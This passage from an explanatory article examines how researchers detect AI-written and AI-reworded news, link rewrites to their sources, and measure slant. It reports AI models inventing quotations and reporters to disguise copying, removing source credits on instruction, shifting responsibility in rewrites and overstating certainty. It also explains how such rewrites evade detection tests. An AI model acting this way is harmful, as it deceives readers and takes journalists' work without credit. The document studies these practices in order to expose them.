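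Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. It labelled 18.8% of them AI-written, which is higher than the 9.1% from 2025. They gathered the articles to test detectors, so the result isn't an estimate for American news as a whole.

### Press releases and the wider web

AI text also reaches newspapers through press releases. Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases on three large American distribution services were AI-written in 2024, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, which announces a study by James Zou's team at Stanford. In English-language press releases from the United Nations, the share rose from 3% in early 2023 to more than 13% in late 2024. The team's software estimates the share of AI text in a large collection but can't tell whether a single release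 is AI-written. Zou considers the figures a lower bound because the software is worse at detecting AI text that people have heavily edited. The data end in September 2024, and AI text on the web has spread faster since then, so the share of AI-written press releases may well be higher now.

If a newspaper prints an AI-written press release unchanged, a detector will probably flag the article even though nobody at the paper used AI. In the Cardiff study of the 2006 British press, 10% of items came entirely from public relations material. If a paper pasted in releases at that rate today, and a quarter of them were AI-written, about 2.5% of its items would contain AI text. The real effect is probably smaller, since journalists often reword releases. AI text can also enter an article through quotations. Russell and colleagues checked 30,462 articles for this and found that 1,376 contained a long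 quotation that Pangram flagged. One was an otherwise human-written story about a grant for planting trees at schools.

AI detectors classify about half of new English-language articles on the web as mainly AI-generated. The digital marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and lists from 2020 to March 2026 and ran them through the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. It counted an article as mainly AI-generated if the detectors found that AI had written or assisted with most of the text. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, then stayed near 50% from early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. The sample includes blog posts and lists as well as news articles, so it is weak evidence of how much journalism is AI-generated.

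Figures for all web pages are lower because many pages are old. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages in the archive for August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, also used this archive and Open Pangram but found only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Pew seems to have used a stricter setting, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more AI text, and Pew didn't correct for this. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's share was over a third.

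### Why none of these figures measures recycling

Detectors estimate whether AI wrote an article, not whether its reporting is original, so a newspaper that recycles nothing can have a higher share of flagged articles than one that recycles a lot. If AI wrote 30 of one newspaper's 100 stories from its own reporters' notes, and staff at another reworded 30 of their rivals' stories by hand, a perfect detector would flag 30% of the first newspaper's stories and none of the second's.

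A better detector would not solve this problem. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. A chatbot's rewording of a rival's story contains human ideas in AI prose, but so does a story it writes from a reporter's own notes. Claude Fable 5.2, which did best overall, correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99% of such texts, but that doesn't show which person or newspaper they came from.

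The Turkish classifier has the same limitation, even though Ozdemir trained it specifically on rewrites. The rewrites were ChatGPT's versions of each outlet's own articles, so the classifier would flag a colleague's report that an editor had polished with ChatGPT just as readily as a competitor's report that an editor had used it to disguise.

Of these studies, Russell and colleagues' comes closest to measuring recycling. They scored how similar the American articles were to one another and found 16,580 that closely resembled at least one other. AP's name appeared on about 4,000 of them, more than any other name, so much of the duplication was ordinary wire copy. Pangram labelled only 3.1% of the exact duplicates AI-generated, so nearly all of this recycling counts as human writing in the 9.1% figure.

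The rate was 14.3% among articles that were similar but not identical. This could be because some papers used AI to reword shared stories, or because a chain used it to produce many similar weather reports. Weather alerts from the chain Advance were among the most common duplicates. Of the roughly 17,000 articles that Pangram flagged as AI-generated, about 1,100 were duplicates. The other flagged articles could still be rewrites of stories that appeared on a television station's website, in a paper without a feed, or outside the three months of the study.

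An AI detector can miss journalism recycled through AI translation. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 100 human-written English articles into Spanish, Pangram labelled only four of the translations as containing AI writing. A Spanish-language site that used AI to translate another outlet's reporting every day could therefore look almost entirely human-written.

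## How a reworded article is linked to its source

An AI-text detector analyzes a single article, but finding where the article's information came from requires comparing it with earlier articles. Rewording removes most of the long shared passages that text-matching software looks for. Names, numbers and mistakes often survive, and publication times can show which article came first.

### Where text matching fails

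In the November 2026 test by Metales and colleagues, text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the rewrites that three language models made from the same 200 articles. The models were Microsoft's phi4, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most of the rewrites scored far below the cut-off, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 for 5-grams. The median reprint scored 0.81, while the median rewrite scored 0.04 for phi4 and 0.06 for the other two models. Two articles with 300 distinct 5-grams each would score 0.04 if they shared about 23, the number in a single 27-word quotation.

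According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), the commercial plagiarism checkers Turnitin and PlagScan often miss machine-paraphrased text, especially when more of the words have changed.

A reworded article can keep little of its source's wording and still be easy for a reader to trace. In March 2026, the Kansas City Star explained in a story why it wasn't naming four high school students who faced criminal charges. Later that day Nota News, a network of local sites run by the AI company Nota, published a reworded version. Poynter (2026) found that it still contained the words "The Star is not naming the students", although it mentioned the Star nowhere else. The two versions of that sentence share three 5-grams out of 39, a Jaccard similarity of 0.08.

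### Counting new names and numbers

Metales and colleagues' alternative ignores the wording and measures entity novelty, the share of names, numbers, dates and quotations in the later article that are missing from the earlier one. A model that rewords an article has no other source of names, while a reporter who covers the event separately will usually speak to different people. For an earlier report *o* and a later report *r* on a similar topic, the test has four steps:

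1. Take the first 2,500 characters of each report, without boilerplate.
2. Extract the items. A free language-processing program called spaCy marks people, organisations, places, dates, sums of money and other numbers, and the software adds any quotation of 15 to 300 characters. Each item counts once, however often it appears. The results are two sets, E(o) and E(r).
3. Compute N(r|o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|, which is the number of items found only in the later report divided by the number of items in the later report.
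4. Flag *r* as a copy of *o* if N is below 0.4.

The invented agency sentence was "The city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Elm Street library." Suppose the software extracts the items 7, 2, Monday and Elm Street from it. The table applies the test to three possible later reports, with the new items in italics.

| Later report | Items | N | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elm Street's library will shut after a 7-2 council vote on Monday." | Elm Street, *7-2*, Monday | 1/3 = 0.33 | Yes |
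| The same sentence, followed by: "My kids learned to read there," said Joan Petrie. | Elm Street, *7-2*, Monday, *the quotation*, *Joan Petrie* | 3/5 = 0.60 | No |
| "Librarian Rosa Imani told the council on Monday that 340 children use the Elm Street library each week." | *Rosa Imani*, Monday, *340*, Elm Street | 2/4 = 0.50 | No |

The test flags the plain rewording, which shares no 5-gram with the original, but only by a narrow margin. Items have to match exactly, so "7-2" counts as new. One such mismatch matters less in a full article, which has many more items.

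The test doesn't measure what a report says about the items. "The city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to keep the Elm Street library" contains the same four items as the original, so its novelty is 0 and the test would flag it as a copy, even though it reports the opposite decision.

The formula divides by the number of items in the later report, so a rewrite can drop most of the original's names and still score low. This is useful for AI rewrites, which often leave out names. In *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated a news market by replacing some of the 104,761 articles that Danish news sites published in 2022 with AI imitations. With all three models they used, the imitations lost names and numbers from their source articles far more often than they added new ones. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment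 News?* (2026) found that AI rewrites of 50 entertainment stories were 40% shorter than the originals and kept only about half of the named entities. A measure that also penalised missing names would make such pairs look less related than they are.

However, the test could miss articles that merge sources. If a model combined two reports that had equal numbers of items and none in common, each report would lack half the items in the merged article. The article's novelty would be 0.5 against either report, and the test would flag neither link. North London News, which the Enfield Dispatch accused of assembling articles from several websites, appears to have worked in roughly this way.

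### How well the test worked

To measure false alarms, Metales and colleagues needed pairs of independent reports on the same event, which are hard to collect automatically. For 167 of the 200 articles, a program found another outlet's report that seemed to cover the same event. The researchers checked 40 of these pairs by hand and found that only 11 were independent reports of one event. In seven pairs, both reports came from the same source. Another 21 pairs covered different events, and one was unclear.

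They therefore put together a second set of 250 pairs of articles with similar headlines that different outlets had published no more than a day apart. Two of the researchers labelled every pair without seeing the test's scores or each other's answers. They agreed on 225 pairs, of which 100 were independent reports, 63 came from the same source, 40 covered different events and 22 were unclear. The table shows how many articles the test would flag at different cut-offs.

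| Flag if N is below | AI rewrites by phi4 | phi4 rewrites with invented details | Independent reports | Articles from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 0 of 100 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 1 of 100 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 5 of 100 | 30% |

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.4 before they ran the test and did not adjust it afterwards, so they did not tune it to improve the results. At 0.4 the test also caught 90% of Gemini's rewrites and 81% of Llama's. The median novelty was 0.21 for phi4's rewrites and 0.68 for the independent reports, and the two groups barely overlapped.

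For the rewrites with invented details, the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations so that the copy would read like separate reporting. Real sites have published similar inventions, such as the non-existent journalist Tom Harris in the article about Barnet. With the invented details added, the share of rewrites the test caught fell to 74%. The test therefore works worst on the most dishonest rewriting, and an operator who knew about it could tell the model to invent more.

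When rewrites are rare, many of a test's flags can be wrong even if it has only one false alarm per 100 independent pairs. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 pairs of articles on the same events, of which 200 are AI rewrites and the rest are independent. The test would correctly flag about 182 pairs and wrongly flag about 98, so about a third of its flags would be mistakes. Because the false alarm rate was measured on only 100 pairs, the true rate could be around 5%. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag 490 pairs, and nearly three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. A later run by the same researchers wrongly merged 1.2% of independent reports, but it reused the same 100 pairs, so it adds little evidence about the true rate.

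The results probably overstate how well the test works in another way, because the researchers left out the 25 pairs they disagreed on, which are likely to be the hardest cases. Both labellers also helped design the test. They worked without seeing the scores, which protects against some bias, but nobody outside the team has labelled the pairs. The rewrites came from three models given the same instructions, including one to keep every name and number, and the originals were English-language articles from 2017 to 2019.

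Metales and colleagues also had phi4 reword 20 articles ten times each, to find out whether an operator could escape the test by publishing many versions. The test missed 6% of the 200 versions, but the misses came from only three articles. If the misses had been random, about nine articles would have had at least one. Whether a rewrite escapes therefore seems to depend mostly on the original. Articles with few names and numbers probably contain too little information for the test to link a rewrite to them.

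### Why journalists' rewrites escape

The test recognised only 11 of the 63 pairs in which people had written two articles from the same source. This is because journalists usually add something, such as a local politician's reaction or a figure from an earlier article, and each addition raises the novelty. In the Elm Street example, the rewrite with Joan Petrie's quotation has a higher novelty than the independent report, even though everything it says about the council's decision comes from the agency.

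The median novelty of the 63 pairs was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 for independent reports, so moving the cut-off wouldn't solve the problem. Raising it to 0.5 would find 30% of the same-source pairs but wrongly flag five times as many independent reports.

Many of the missed articles would belong in the category that Clough and colleagues called partially derived from agency copy, which was also the hardest for their program to recognise. A single label doesn't suit such an article well. Its basic facts come from the agency, so it doesn't independently confirm them, but the quotation from a resident is new reporting. Comparing articles by paragraph or sentence would work better, because the software could link only the agency's part to its source.

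### Entity novelty against its rivals

Researchers have several other ways to compare articles that share few long passages. TF-IDF compares word counts, as Cagé and colleagues and Boumans and colleagues did, but gives more weight to rare words. A language model can also turn each text into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and gives the pair one score. Search engines use some of these models, called rerankers, to put the most relevant results first. Entity overlap, which leaves out quotations, is the share of the later article's named entities that also appear in the earlier one.

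Metales and colleagues ran all of these measures on the same articles and scored each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy looks more like a copy than a randomly chosen independent report does. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1. The last column of the table uses the journalists' same-source articles in place of AI rewrites. The middle column gives the share of phi4's rewrites that each measure caught when its cut-off was set to flag 5% of the 167 automatically chosen reports.

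| Measure | AUC, phi4's rewrites | Rewrites caught | AUC, journalists' same-source articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, 5-grams | 0.92 | 6% | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Sentence embeddings (five models) | 0.87–0.97 | 46–75% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Cross-encoders (two models) | 0.66–0.81 | 27–36% | 0.61–0.76 |
| Entity overlap | 0.99 | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |
| Entity novelty with quotations | 0.98 | 91% | 0.61–0.63 |

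Entity overlap did at least as well as entity novelty on every set of AI rewrites, and slightly better when phi4 had invented details, because made-up quotations count as new information. So the useful signal came from names and numbers, and quotations added nothing. Matching quotations alone gave an AUC of only 0.58.

TF-IDF is much older and simpler than entity novelty, but its AUC was as high. The large gap between them in the middle column is unreliable because the cut-off may be too strict. It flags 5% of the 167 reports, or about eight, as false alarms. If the 40 pairs checked by hand were typical, about 29 of the reports came from the same source as the article they were paired with, so some of those false alarms may be correct links. This probably hurts 5-gram matching and TF-IDF most, since they are best at finding same-source articles by journalists.

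The measures of meaning did worse because a rewrite and an independent report mean much the same thing. Both say that a council voted to close a library. An embedding condenses an article's meaning into one list of numbers, in which the difference between Rosa Imani and Joan Petrie hardly counts. Depending on the model, the median similarity to the original was 0.89 to 0.98 for a rewrite and 0.84 to 0.94 for the independent reports that the researchers had confirmed by hand. The reranker did worst of these measures on AI rewrites. It is built to find text that is relevant to a query, and two reporters' accounts of the same vote are equally relevant.

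No measure in the table did well in all three columns. Matching 5-grams had a high AUC for both kinds of article but caught only 6% of phi4's rewrites. Matching words works best on journalists' articles because journalists keep some of the agency's sentences and add names. Language models change nearly all the sentences but keep the names, so comparing names works best on their rewrites. Metales and colleagues used text matching and entity novelty together, which covers both cases but can still miss an article that changes the sentences and also adds names.

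### Matching sentences across languages

These tests all started with two articles that somebody had already paired up. In practice, a researcher usually has one suspicious article and doesn't know which of millions of earlier articles to compare it with. *What's in the News?* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that would collect articles about the same event, match their paragraphs even if someone had reworded them, and use publication times to draw arrows from earlier paragraphs to later ones. The paper does not test the proposal.

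Kuntur and colleagues did something similar with sentences in their study of the Slovenian Press Agency. They had 1,037 of the agency's English-language articles, from October 2023 and February 2025, and 237,551 articles that foreign agencies had sent it in the same periods. The foreign articles were in seven languages, so the researchers could not match words. They used a multilingual embedding model, which gives a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers. They compared each Slovenian agency sentence with every foreign sentence from the same day and kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.

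This produced 8,432 pairs of similar sentences. The researchers then used time stamps to remove every pair in which the foreign article reached the agency after the agency had created its own, since it can't have been the source. That left 4,004 pairs. When one sentence matched several foreign articles, they kept only the article that arrived first, which left 1,087 pairs.

More than half of the original matches pointed to articles that had not yet arrived, so similar sentences often appear in articles that weren't the source. This is most likely because several agencies report the same event or quote the same statement. Some of the matches that passed the time test must have the same explanation, and checking time stamps can't remove them.

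Their headline figure, that 52% of the agency's articles reused foreign reports, may also be too high. Their results table lists only 387 articles (37%) with a match that passed the time test. They say that 1.6% of the foreign articles were reused, which would be about 3,800, but the table lists 2,070. Both gaps could arise if the headline percentages include articles whose only matches failed the time test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so 37% is the safer figure.

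In nearly all the matches, the journalists had combined or split sentences rather than copying a single sentence across. They also tended to write their own openings. Only 203 of the 1,087 matched sentences came from the beginning of the Slovenian agency's article. Some text-matching studies save time by comparing only the opening of each article, which would miss much of this reuse.

The embedding model had trouble distinguishing rewording from mere resemblance. Kuntur and colleagues tested it on pairs of English texts that other researchers had labelled as paraphrases or not. Average similarity was 0.81 for the paraphrases and 0.78 for the others. In one non-paraphrase, a speaker who could "easily believe" something in the original could not believe it in the new version. Matching sentences in reused Wikipedia passages averaged between 0.59 and 0.69 depending on the language, so a cut-off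 of 0.6 would also miss many real cases.

Time stamps worked unusually well in this study because every foreign article passed through the agency's system, which recorded when it arrived. Nicholls compared public news sites and found the publication times shown on them too unreliable to use. Even with perfect times, the earliest similar article is only the most likely source. If an Italian agency reported a speech at 10:00 and a German one at 10:05, the method would pick the Italian report as the source, even if the Slovenian journalist had read only the German one.

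### Copied mistakes

A shared mistake can be better evidence that two articles are linked than shared correct information. If a council voted on Monday and two reporters both write Tuesday, one of them probably copied the other, or both used the same faulty source. Two reporters who correctly write Monday may have reported the vote independently.

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct fact. Suppose a reporter working alone gets a date right 95% of the time, and otherwise picks one of five plausible wrong dates at random. The chance that two independent reporters print the same wrong date is 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 5, or one in 2,000. If the second reporter copies the first, they share a wrong date whenever the first is wrong, which is one time in 20. The shared mistake is therefore 100 times as likely with copying as without it. A shared correct date is only about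 1.05 times as likely (0.95 compared with 0.95 × 0.95), so it is almost no evidence of copying.

Researchers who combine databases developed this argument further. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) allows for sources that copy only some of their data and for uncertainty about which values are true. In one of its worked examples, a shared value that is almost certainly false is about 49 times as likely if one source copies the other. *Data Fusion* (2015) also counts two sources as copying when both take their data from a third, which matches the definition of dependence used for news. For example, ten newspapers could repeat a mistake from the same press release without reading each other's articles.

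The Cardiff researchers relied on this kind of evidence when they traced the Express's wrong tax year to the Press Association. In a recent case involving AI, Poynter found more than 70 stories on Nota News sites that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit, and some repeated the originals' errors. Jorge Rodríguez, who edited several of the sites, confirmed the link when he admitted putting local outlets' articles through Nota's AI tools and publishing the results under his own name. Before that, Nota's chief executive had said that its staff wrote and fact-checked every story, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026).

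The software can also add new mistakes. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) describes Prism News, a company that runs more than 200 AI-generated sites. One of its articles put Traverse City, a town in northern Michigan, in the southwest of the state. An error like this suggests that no local person wrote or checked the article, but it doesn't identify the source, because no earlier article contains it. By contrast, the story a London site published about a school in the wrong Enfield was easy to trace because only one Enfield had that school.

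### Quotations and leftover text

Automated quotation matching did badly in the tests by Metales and colleagues, but quotations are useful to an investigator who can call the people quoted. Sara Rubin, the editor of the California newspaper Monterey County Weekly, noticed that a new site called Royal Eagle News was publishing stories very similar to the paper's own. The wording was slightly different, but some quotations were identical. These could have come from a public meeting that both outlets attended, so Rubin asked the people quoted. Two county supervisors and an advocate said Royal Eagle News had never interviewed them. Like the Weekly, the site had reported that the sheriff declined to comment, but her office said the site never asked for comment. The site's creator took it down within hours of Rubin's call and would not answer specific questions about how it worked.

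Interlochen Public Radio used the same approach with a chicken farmer whom Prism had written about, and who had never spoken to anyone at Prism. Prism had summarised a story from the local broadcaster UpNorthLive, along with its photographs. Asking the subjects takes time, but it can show that the outlet did no interviews, which similar wording alone can't do.

Sometimes fragments of the source's wording survive. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) linked an article on GlobalVillageSpace.com to one in the New York Times because both used phrases such as "passion for music" and "escape from the football field". A reworded article can also keep the source's structure. Poynter (2024) found a copy of one of its own articles in which nearly every sentence had been reworded with odd word choices, but the material was in the same order and Poynter's artwork and logo were still there.

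The most direct evidence is text about the rewriting that the operator forgot to delete. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French-language articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets in a pro-Russian influence campaign. One article ended with a checklist in which the model confirmed that it had extracted an article, rewritten it in French, changed the wording while keeping the substance, and removed every reference to other media. The checklist listed some of the removed outlets, including the magazine Le Point, which gives a reader a few places to look for the original.

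Icard and colleagues found traces of this kind on 50 of the 84 sites. This count is approximate and much weaker evidence than the checklist, because they searched with another language model and did not check its results against human judgements. They also counted stray English text as a trace, including an invitation to subscribe by email that could have come from an ordinary website template.

An instruction to remove references to other media also makes the articles harder to trace, because an article that has lost its credits and most of its quotations gives an investigator much less to check. Sentences with quotations made up 11% of the text on these sites and 32% in a comparison set from the mainstream French press. The two collections differ in many ways, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap.

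The sites were easier to link to one another than to their sources. Nearly 10% of their articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of mainstream press articles. Ordinary text matching can therefore uncover a network that publishes the same rewrite on several sites, even when it can't find the original.

### Timing and ownership

Publication times help to show which article could have been the source, but a short gap between two articles is weak evidence of copying. Cagé and colleagues found that in half of French news events a second outlet published within 22 minutes, often because both subscribed to the same agency. Timing is more useful alongside other evidence. 404 Media described how Worldtimetodays.com published an article on Star Wars fandom one day after a very similar one appeared on the entertainment site Distractify,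 and both had the same author photograph. The subject wasn't breaking news, so the two outlets had no obvious reason to cover it in the same week. A site that repeatedly published a day after the same local paper, on stories nobody else had covered, would be more suspicious.

Most automatic methods compare only articles that appeared close together. Kuntur and colleagues compared articles from the same day, Metales and colleagues allowed one day either side, and Boumans and colleagues allowed up to two days. These limits reduce computation and avoid confusing similar events, but they miss old stories that are reported again as new. On 3 March 2026, Nota News reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. Its source was a story that the television station KSL had published on 29 February 2024. The bill had since become law and its sponsor had left the legislature.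 A program that looked back two days would have found no source and might have classed the article as original.

Newspapers with the same owner often share articles by arrangement, so a match that looks like theft may be legitimate. A register of newspaper owners would identify these shared owners without any comparison of text. Metales and colleagues suggest using ownership, agency credits, timing and shared errors alongside their test, but they haven't yet measured how much these would help.

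Ownership records are least complete for rewriting sites, where they would be most useful. A newspaper chain lists its titles, while the operator of a rewriting site may use invented reporters and give no contact details. Even when the owner is known, as with Prism's sites, this shows only that the owner's sites are not separate sources. An investigator still has to find the newspaper or broadcaster that did the original reporting.

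## How changes of angle are measured

A rewrite can change the angle of a story, giving readers a different idea of the event, while keeping every name and number correct. Linking the rewrite to its source shows where the information came from but not how the angle changed, so researchers have to compare the two articles piece by piece. They look at which facts the rewrite keeps and which it puts first, what tone it takes, who seems responsible, and whom it addresses.

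### Counting the facts

Suppose the invented agency story about the library had continued:

> The city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to close the Elm Street library. The closure will save $400,000 a year, Mayor Dana Holt said. The city has a $2 million deficit. About 600 people use the library each week, and the nearest other branch is on Mill Road, three miles away.

One website rewrites it for readers who dislike public spending:

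> Taxpayers will save $400,000 a year after the city council voted 7 to 2 on Monday to shut the ageing Elm Street library, Mayor Dana Holt said. The city has a $2 million deficit.

Another rewrites it for people who want to keep libraries open:

> About 600 people a week will lose their library after the city council voted on Monday to shut the Elm Street branch despite protests. They will have to travel three miles to Mill Road.

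| Fact in the agency story | Savings version | Library users' version |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library | Kept | Kept |
| The vote was 7 to 2 | Kept | Dropped |
| The vote was on Monday | Kept | Kept |
| The closure will save $400,000 a year | Kept, first | Dropped |
| The mayor gave that figure | Kept | Dropped |
| The city has a $2 million deficit | Kept | Dropped |
| About 600 people use the library each week | Dropped | Kept, first |
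| The nearest other branch is three miles away | Dropped | Kept |
| *Added by the rewrite* | *The library is ageing* | *People protested* |

Two rates summarise the table:

retention rate = source facts kept ÷ all facts in the source

addition rate = facts missing from the source ÷ all facts in the rewrite

The savings version keeps six of the eight facts, a retention rate of 0.75. One of its seven facts is new, so its addition rate is 1/7, or 0.14. The users' version has a retention rate of 4/8, or 0.5, and an addition rate of 1/5, or 0.2. Neither version contradicts the source, but one that called the vote unanimous would. Researchers need to count such errors separately because a wrong fact lowers the retention rate by the same amount as a missing one.

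The entity-novelty test classes both versions as plain copies. If the software extracts the names, places, day and figures, it finds seven items in the savings version and five in the users' version, all of which also appear in the agency story. Both versions therefore score 0, below the cut-off of 0.4. The test misses the added claims because they contain no names or numbers.

The two rates show how much changed but not in which direction. For that, a researcher can count the facts that help each side. The savings version keeps all three facts about money and neither of the two about the library's users, and the other version does the reverse. Sometimes omitting one fact is enough to change the angle. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Grok rewrite a story that involved a bombing and a travel ban. Reviewers noticed that a rewrite had hidden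 the fact that the bomber was Egyptian. The ban did not cover Egypt, so a reader could no longer see that the ban would not have kept the bomber out.

The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the story into facts. If the decision, the margin and the day counted as one fact, the agency story would have six, and the savings version would keep four, or 67%.

Software can count some details across many articles. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three language models rewrite 2,000 news articles, once as a summary about 55% as long and once as a story told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or an onlooker. The summaries kept 56% of the place names and the stories kept 32%. The loss in the summaries is about what shortening alone would cause, so a retention rate means little unless the change in length is also reported.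 The software counted only exact matches, so it missed places that a model had described in other words.

### Order, wording and responsibility

Framing is the choice of which parts of a story to include and emphasize. A writer can frame a story without dropping any facts. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, distinguished three ways of doing this: loaded wording, the choice of who appears to act, and the order of information. Liu had a language model write nine slanted versions of each of 60 news articles and record every edit. The strongest versions had either six changes of wording, three changes to who appeared to act, or a new opening and order.

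Order is the easiest of these to count. The $400,000 moves from fourth place to first in the savings version, and the 600 visitors move from seventh to first in the users' version. The headline needs its own score because many people read nothing else. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability* sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines into five levels of framing intensity.

Changes to who appears responsible are harder to catch. Park and colleagues give the example of "The army burned the village" becoming "the village burned". The second sentence doesn't contradict the first, so a fact-checker comparing claims one at a time would pass it. The researchers found 562 stories with no contradictions of the source. In 34% of these, at least one of two AI judges flagged the model's version for distorting who did what to whom, or why. Both judges flagged a distortion in only 27 stories, or about 5%. Where the direction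 was clear, two-thirds of the distortions involving a perpetrator made the perpetrator look less responsible.

These figures probably overstate the problem for news, because the models were writing stories from a narrator's point of view. Both judges found such a distortion in 6.4% of the stories but only 0.4% of the summaries, which are closer to what a rewriting site publishes.

Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models distorted the certainty of scientific claims in 44% to 75% of their news-style rewrites, depending on the model, compared with 24% for science news written by people. The people and the models did not work from the same claims under the same instructions, so the gap may partly reflect different material.

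Software usually measures tone by scoring words as positive or negative. These scores are a poor guide to an article's political stance, since a report on a protest can sound angry and still support the protesters. An article's intended audience is even harder to measure. Coders can note whom the article seems to address, using clues such as "taxpayers" in the savings version, but the clearest evidence is the instruction the operator gave the model.

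### Who decides that an article is slanted

Researchers usually write definitions of each frame or stance and have at least two people label the same articles separately. They then check how often the coders agree, allowing for chance, with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 articles neutral and 10 slanted, and agree on 84. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore only (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The labellers in Metales and colleagues' study of near-copies also agreed on 84 of 100 pairs, but their kappa was 0.80 because they chose among nine labels, which made chance agreement much less likely.

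Language models are much cheaper than human coders, but they tend to favour their own writing. Park and colleagues therefore gave each rewrite only to the two models that had not produced it. This removes one bias, but it doesn't make the judges reliable. On distortions of responsibility, pairs of judges disagreed 66% of the time when a perpetrator was involved and 3% of the time otherwise.

Three of the researchers then relabelled 50 of the disputed cases. They agreed more often on whether the model had changed something than on whether the narrator's point of view justified the change. Where the AI judges had split over justification, the researchers' kappa was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. Agreement on ordinary articles would be better, since these were the hardest cases, but some labels of slant depend on who does the labelling.

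Liu's recorded edits provide a stricter test because the right answer is known. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, had to name the kind of slant in each article and whether it helped or hurt its target. DeepSeek and Qwen each got both right for 13% of the slanted versions, and Kimi did for 31%. DeepSeek also reported slant in 17% of the original articles, Qwen in 25% and Kimi in 75%. Some of those reports may be correct, since ordinary news can be slanted too. Still, if 100 of 1,000 rewrites were slanted, even DeepSeek would wrongly flag about 150 of the other 900 at its 17% rate.

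The models were no better at removing slant. They undid only 4% to 7% of the recorded edits and were least likely to undo changes of order.

A slanted headline can also mislead the judge. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families changed their ratings of how misleading or serious a story was when its headline changed. The effect on seriousness shrank substantially when the models also received the article, so a judge that scores rewrites from headlines alone is likely to make avoidable mistakes.

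### What slanted rewrites do to readers

Khatiwada and colleagues tested readers' reactions to slanted rewrites in an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. GPT and Grok rewrote an article about local emergency managers who were not counting on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The four versions combined neutral or emotionally extreme language with balanced or one-sided coverage. Gemini and Claude checked that the versions followed the instructions, and three political scientists reviewed them.

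Forty-five American participants recruited online read each version, and another 45 read the original. The table gives their average ratings, with trust and perceived bias on a seven-point scale and the emotions on a five-point scale.

| | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Extreme, balanced | Extreme, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.20 | 5.44 | 5.42 |
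| Perceived bias | 5.00 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Disgust was significantly higher for both extreme versions than for the original, and anxiety was significantly higher for the one that was also one-sided.

The researchers then told participants that AI had modified the article, showed them the original and asked again. Trust fell by about 0.26 points on average. The paper's abstract describes disclosure as improving trust, but its results show this small fall. Because participants learned about the AI and saw the original at the same time, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

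The lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence that slant is harmless. Everyone read about the same subject, and 45 people per version is too few to detect small differences. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written answers as copied, off-topic, AI-generated or otherwise unusable. They kept those participants' ratings, and careless ratings would make any real difference harder to detect.

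The one-sided versions may not have been very one-sided either. The researchers classed each sentence as for, neutral or against, and calculated the entropy of the three shares, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 if every sentence falls into one class and about 1.58 if the sentences divide equally. The one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22, only slightly below the balanced versions' 1.40 and 1.37. Entropy is also a poor measure of balance, because an article with half its sentences for and half against scores 1.0, lower than the 1.30 of an article with 60% for, 30% neutral and 10% against.

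### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best-documented case of slanted rewriting is DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, describe it as part of a Russian influence operation. The site planted false stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, among many recycled articles that made it look real.

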